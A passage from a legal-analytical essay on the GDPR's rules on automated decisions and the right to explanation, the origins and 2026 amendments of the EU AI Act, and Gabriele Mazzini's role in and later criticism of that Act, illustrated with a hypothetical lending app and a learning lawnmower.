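The Commission's 2025 proposal would settle this in the lender's favour by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to this and to the article's new structure, which would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the two data protection bodies also want the prohibition kept. In a draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) returned to the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. The final test of necessity will depend on the negotiations with Parliament.

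The other possible justification is *explicit consent*. In May, Ana tapped "allow" when her phone asked whether the app could see her location. That was at most consent to collecting data, but the lender also needs her explicit agreement to the automated decision. Her consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is no loan. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data and still use the service, if necessary by paying an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. By analogy, the lender should probably let Ana apply with payslips instead, so consent is an even weaker basis for the lender now than it was in 2019.

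If either justification succeeds, Ana can still demand that a person review the refusal, put her side of the story and contest the result.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

To contest the refusal, Ana would need to know the reasons for it. Mazzini devoted five pages to the "right of explanation", more than to any one of the conditions in Article 22. This right was then perhaps the most disputed point in the GDPR.

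Sceptics pointed out that Article 22 lists the safeguards a company must provide, and an explanation is not among them. It appears only in a non-binding recital. Articles 13 to 15 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but a company must give much of that information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, Ana could learn how the app scores people in general, but not why it refused her. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) similarly describes these articles as mainly a right to information, with no substantive right to a detailed explanation.

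Supporters replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who has to guess what went wrong. They also noted that Article 15 lets people ask for information at any time, including after a decision. The sceptics were more convincing on Article 22, whose wording is hard to argue against, but their argument about timing was always weak for Article 15.

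The Court of Justice mostly sided with the supporters in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

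The lender might have to tell Ana that it would have approved the loan if her phone had shown fewer late-night calls. That explanation is useful to her and does not require the lender to publish its model. But such explanations can be hard to produce honestly for a complex model, because changing one input may alter the effect of others, and a short explanation may leave out what mattered most.

*The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still describes the existence of the right to an explanation as the main dispute in the research. The Austrian ruling largely settled that dispute for decisions covered by Article 22, but how much detail a company must give remains unsettled. Mazzini's headings do not show which side he took. They place the right within his discussion of automated decisions under Article 22, whereas the Court found it in the right of access under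 Article 15.

The GDPR right to an explanation is weakest where a human takes a real part in the decision, because the duty to explain the logic is tied to automated decisions under Article 22. The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers one whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing. Ana can therefore ask for a clear explanation and a human review of her December refusal even if an employee made the final decision. The directive also requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the app's owner will have difficulty showing that her battery level qualifies.

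## How far the chapter foreshadowed the AI Act

Mazzini wrote the chapter in 2019 and designed the Commission's proposal for the AI Act two years later. The chapter and the Act overlap a good deal in subject matter, but this alone does not show that the chapter was a first sketch of the Act. The Commission had other sources, and a heading in the chapter may match an article in the Act because both derive from the same older law.

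### The 2021 proposal

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. It proposed to ban four practices, including social scoring by public authorities and some kinds of manipulation. Companies could sell high-risk systems only if the systems met requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and passed a conformity assessment. The Commission would require only disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems. It proposed no requirements for the rest but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

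A system could be high-risk because it kept a regulated product, such as a medical device, safe, or because it was put to a use listed as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring. In *EU AI Act*, the slides for a talk in Zurich, Mazzini (2025) described the proposal's approach as "99% product legislation", with simple rules for most of the rest.

### Safety and risk

The chapter and the proposal look most alike on product safety. The Act defines risk as product safety law does, and Mazzini's chapter had a heading on the relationship between safety and risk. But the Commission did not need the chapter for this. Mazzini and Bagni write that the proposal followed the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product laws since 2008. Under that template, legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and makers put a CE mark on products that pass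 the check. The chapter and the proposal therefore share a source, and no heading in the chapter indicates that Mazzini suggested extending the template to AI in general.

The Act's risk tiers also use the idea of risk differently. A lawnmower manufacturer has to estimate how likely an injury is, whereas under the Act, legislators did most of the sorting themselves by listing uses. A model that scores borrowers is therefore high-risk no matter how rarely it makes a mistake.

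The larger novelty was that in 2021 the Commission put many automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs and school places, under a law modelled on product safety. Mazzini's 2019 chapter spent sixteen pages on automated decisions about people, but treated them under personal data and discussed product safety in a separate part. Nothing in its contents list indicates that the product safety method could be applied to those decisions.

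The chapter at least identified the tension between safety law and AI products that learn, which the proposal tried to resolve. Under the proposal, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) could set out in advance how the system might change through learning. Those changes would not require a new assessment, but other substantial changes would.

### Consumers

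The proposal would have banned AI that exploits a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability to "materially distort" someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Much of this wording, including "materially distort", comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, though the Commission left out credulity as a vulnerability and required a more serious kind of harm. Mazzini had studied consumer law for the chapter and may well have introduced the wording, but anyone drafting a ban on manipulation in Brussels would have looked at that directive. The ban does not use the concept of the average consumer, which appears in his heading.

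The link between Mazzini's heading on information duties and the duty to disclose AI is weaker. Consumer law requires information mainly so that buyers can choose well. But when Mazzini explained to Samila why people should be told they are talking to a chatbot, he cited human dignity and agency. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the Commission published in April 2019, are a closer source. The group wrote that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. The proposal had no rules on contractual fairness.

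### Automated decisions and liability

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people have a human review certain decisions. The Commission's proposal applied earlier in the process, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can understand, override or stop them. In its guidelines, the expert group had put human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, and had cited the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions when explaining that requirement. So the GDPR rule that Mazzini analysed probably influenced the Act's oversight rule indirectly, through the guidelines.

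The right to an explanation is the strongest evidence against reading the chapter as a first sketch of the AI Act. Mazzini gave it five pages in 2019, but the 2021 proposal he drafted contained no such right. Parliament added it later, in what is now Article 86. People can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

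The chapter's discussion of liability has no counterpart in the Act either. The Commission addressed compensation in separate proposals in 2022, which Mazzini lists in his slides among the "parallel initiatives".

### The White Paper and what came later

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 is a much better candidate for a first sketch of the AI Act than Mazzini's chapter. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness, accuracy and human oversight, with a conformity assessment before sale. The AI Act proposal lists nearly the same requirements. According to the law review article *A proposal for AI Change*, the Commission drew, as expected, on the White Paper and the expert group's guidelines. *AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2021) looks at how ethical guidelines and law interact. In this case, the Commission proposed to make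 several of the guidelines legally binding two years after they came out.

Mazzini co-wrote the White Paper, so some of his earlier thinking may have reached the Act through it. He told Spence that his years of studying AI's legal implications had put him in a good position to contribute. This suggests that the research behind the chapter prepared him for the drafting, but it does not show that any particular article of the Act came from the chapter.

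Some of the Act's best-known parts, such as the limits on facial recognition by police, have no equivalent in the chapter's contents list. The biggest gap is general-purpose models, which can write, translate or program and which other companies build into their products. Mazzini could hardly have covered them in 2019, and the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. He told Samila that Parliament and the Council added such rules after ChatGPT appeared, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

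The negotiators had to choose a test for that category very quickly. They settled on the amount of computation used in training, partly because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had emphasised it. A model counts as systemic if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, although the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds. This test is very different from the chapter's product-law approach, which starts from what a product is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess.

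### The lawnmower and the lending app under the Act

The EU rewrote the Act's timetable in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans apply.
- 2 August 2025: the rules on general-purpose models apply.
- 2 August 2026: most other rules apply, including the duty to disclose AI.
- 2 December 2026: two further bans apply, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material.
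- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules apply to the listed uses, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products.

The learning lawnmower now falls almost entirely outside the Act. Under the 2024 text, the Act's requirements would have applied directly to AI that keeps machinery safe. Under the July amendment, machinery law covers such AI instead, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament had wanted to treat all the regulated products this way, but the final text does so only for machinery. The amendment therefore returns the mower to the field of law in which Mazzini discussed safety in 2019.

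The software that stops the blade is clearly a "safety component", because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The recitals exclude systems that serve only convenience, but the maker would have a poor argument that the learning feature is one of them, because it spares the owner needless stops by changing when the blade stops.

None of this helps the child injured by a mower sold in April 2026. If the maker launches a new model in 2029, the machinery rules should require it to keep logs, monitor the mower after sale and report serious accidents. The maker would also have to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's own outputs distort what it learns next. An injured child's family could get much of the evidence it needs from the logs. Human oversight would help less, since it was the owner who, by pressing "continue", taught this mower not to stop.

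The lending app's May offer and December refusal raise different questions. Only the Act's bans could apply to the May offer, which reached Ana late at night before payday. The final Act widened the 2021 wording to cover people who are vulnerable because of their "social or economic situation", and its recitals include financial harm. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the fairly close example of an algorithm that targets predatory loans at people in poor areas and desperate financial circumstances. But the harm must be significant, and the extra interest on one €500 loan probably isn't. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the set of bans ill-defined, and Ana would have trouble predicting how a court would rule.

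The model that timed and priced the offer is not on the high-risk list. Mazzini and Bagni divide AI in finance into uses that affect access to services, uses that personalise services and uses that affect only economic interests. They put pricing strategies in the last group. The Commission chose to regulate only credit scoring and assessments of creditworthiness. Ana's case shows the weakness of that division, because a high enough price can deny a person access as effectively as a refusal.

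The December refusal does come from a high-risk use. The 2021 proposal would have exempted the lender if it were a small firm using its own model, but Parliament removed the exemption. From 2 December 2027 such a lender will have to check its training data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and assess the effect on fundamental rights. It will carry out the conformity assessment itself, because only biometric systems among the listed uses can require an outside body.

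Even then, the rules may never apply to this model. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in use before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. Lenders replace their models fairly often, so the exemption may not last, but it gives them some reason to leave an old model unchanged. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. Ana probably can't rely on it for her December refusal, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule classifying credit scoring as high-risk does not yet apply. For now, the explanation she can get comes from the GDPR and consumer credit law.

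### Is product law the right model for rights?

The main objection to the Act's design is that product-safety methods do not protect fundamental rights well. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument about the draft in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung made it about the final text in a 2025 handbook chapter. Product law leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which private bodies write. Those bodies know a lot about the physical dangers of products but have little experience with discrimination or privacy. The University of Aberdeen, in its response to the draft, noted that the main justification for the law was to remove barriers between national markets.

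Ana's lender might find that its model rejects night-shift workers more often than others who repay equally well. A standard can specify how to measure the gap. But it is a political and legal question how large a gap is acceptable, and whether the lender should be reading data from people's phones at all. The people affected have little say in how a standards committee answers such questions.

In his article with Bagni, Mazzini defends the model partly on practical grounds. The EU had used it for years, including for medical devices that contain AI, so companies and authorities knew how it worked. He told Samila that broad requirements combined with standards let developers find their own technical solutions. He and Bagni add that the Commission designed the Act to work alongside existing law on data protection and other fundamental rights.

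That last argument answers much of the objection. The AI Act does not have to be Ana's only protection, and the documents and logs it requires could help her prove a claim under another law. But the argument does not justify leaving the hard judgements to standards bodies. Parliament partly met the objection by adding the right to an explanation, a right to complain to an authority and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. In practice, the standards were also late, and the EU gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

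### Mazzini's later criticism

Mazzini began criticising the Act publicly around the time he left the Commission. In the summer of 2024 he told Samila that he was not sure the EU had found the right balance for small companies. By September, Androuët, a member of the European Parliament, had questioned the Commission about his views in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The notes to SHIFT's podcast *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025) link his resignation to worries about implementation and European competitiveness.

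In March 2025 Mazzini went further, telling Spence that the Act was perhaps too broad and that Parliament and the Council had kept adding obligations instead of refining the text. He objected in particular to Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, which he thought unnecessary because the GDPR already regulated profiling. In April he said that he would now start sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses, but still believed in regulating AI. In his Zurich slides from August, he counted 144 pages of law and more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission.

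Mazzini gave his harshest assessment of the Act to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said the rules on general-purpose models were rushed because of alarm over ChatGPT and the approaching end of the EU's legislative term. ChatGPT came out six days before the Council settled its position on the Act, which had been written without such models in mind. He wanted the EU to stop the Act and undo the parts that already applied, or change it substantially. He also doubted whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all, and said it would have been better to "close specific legal gaps".

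Mazzini was already complaining about alarmism while still at the Commission, when he said in an interview, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How can we reach international consensus on AI regulation?*, that fears of an AI apocalypse were not well founded. But haste explains only part of what he dislikes. As Silicon Continent points out, the high-risk categories predate ChatGPT. The decision to write one law for all sectors, which he had helped to carry out, also predates it.

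Closing specific gaps is much closer to the approach of the chapter, which goes through existing law one field at a time and looks for points of friction. There is some evidence that Mazzini held this view in between. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon recalls him pointing out, in early discussions of the Act, how much existing regulation already covered AI, though Erixon adds that the analyses behind the proposal contained little about this. Erixon is a critic of the Act writing years later, so he may mainly remember the views he shares with Mazzini. In his Zurich slides, Mazzini lists "build on and leverage what exists" among his original objectives.

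Mazzini most plausibly started from existing law, accepted the political decision to add a general law, tried to keep that law narrow, and later came to think the decision was a mistake. The chapter's headings fit that account, but they would fit just as well if he had already wanted a new law in 2019.
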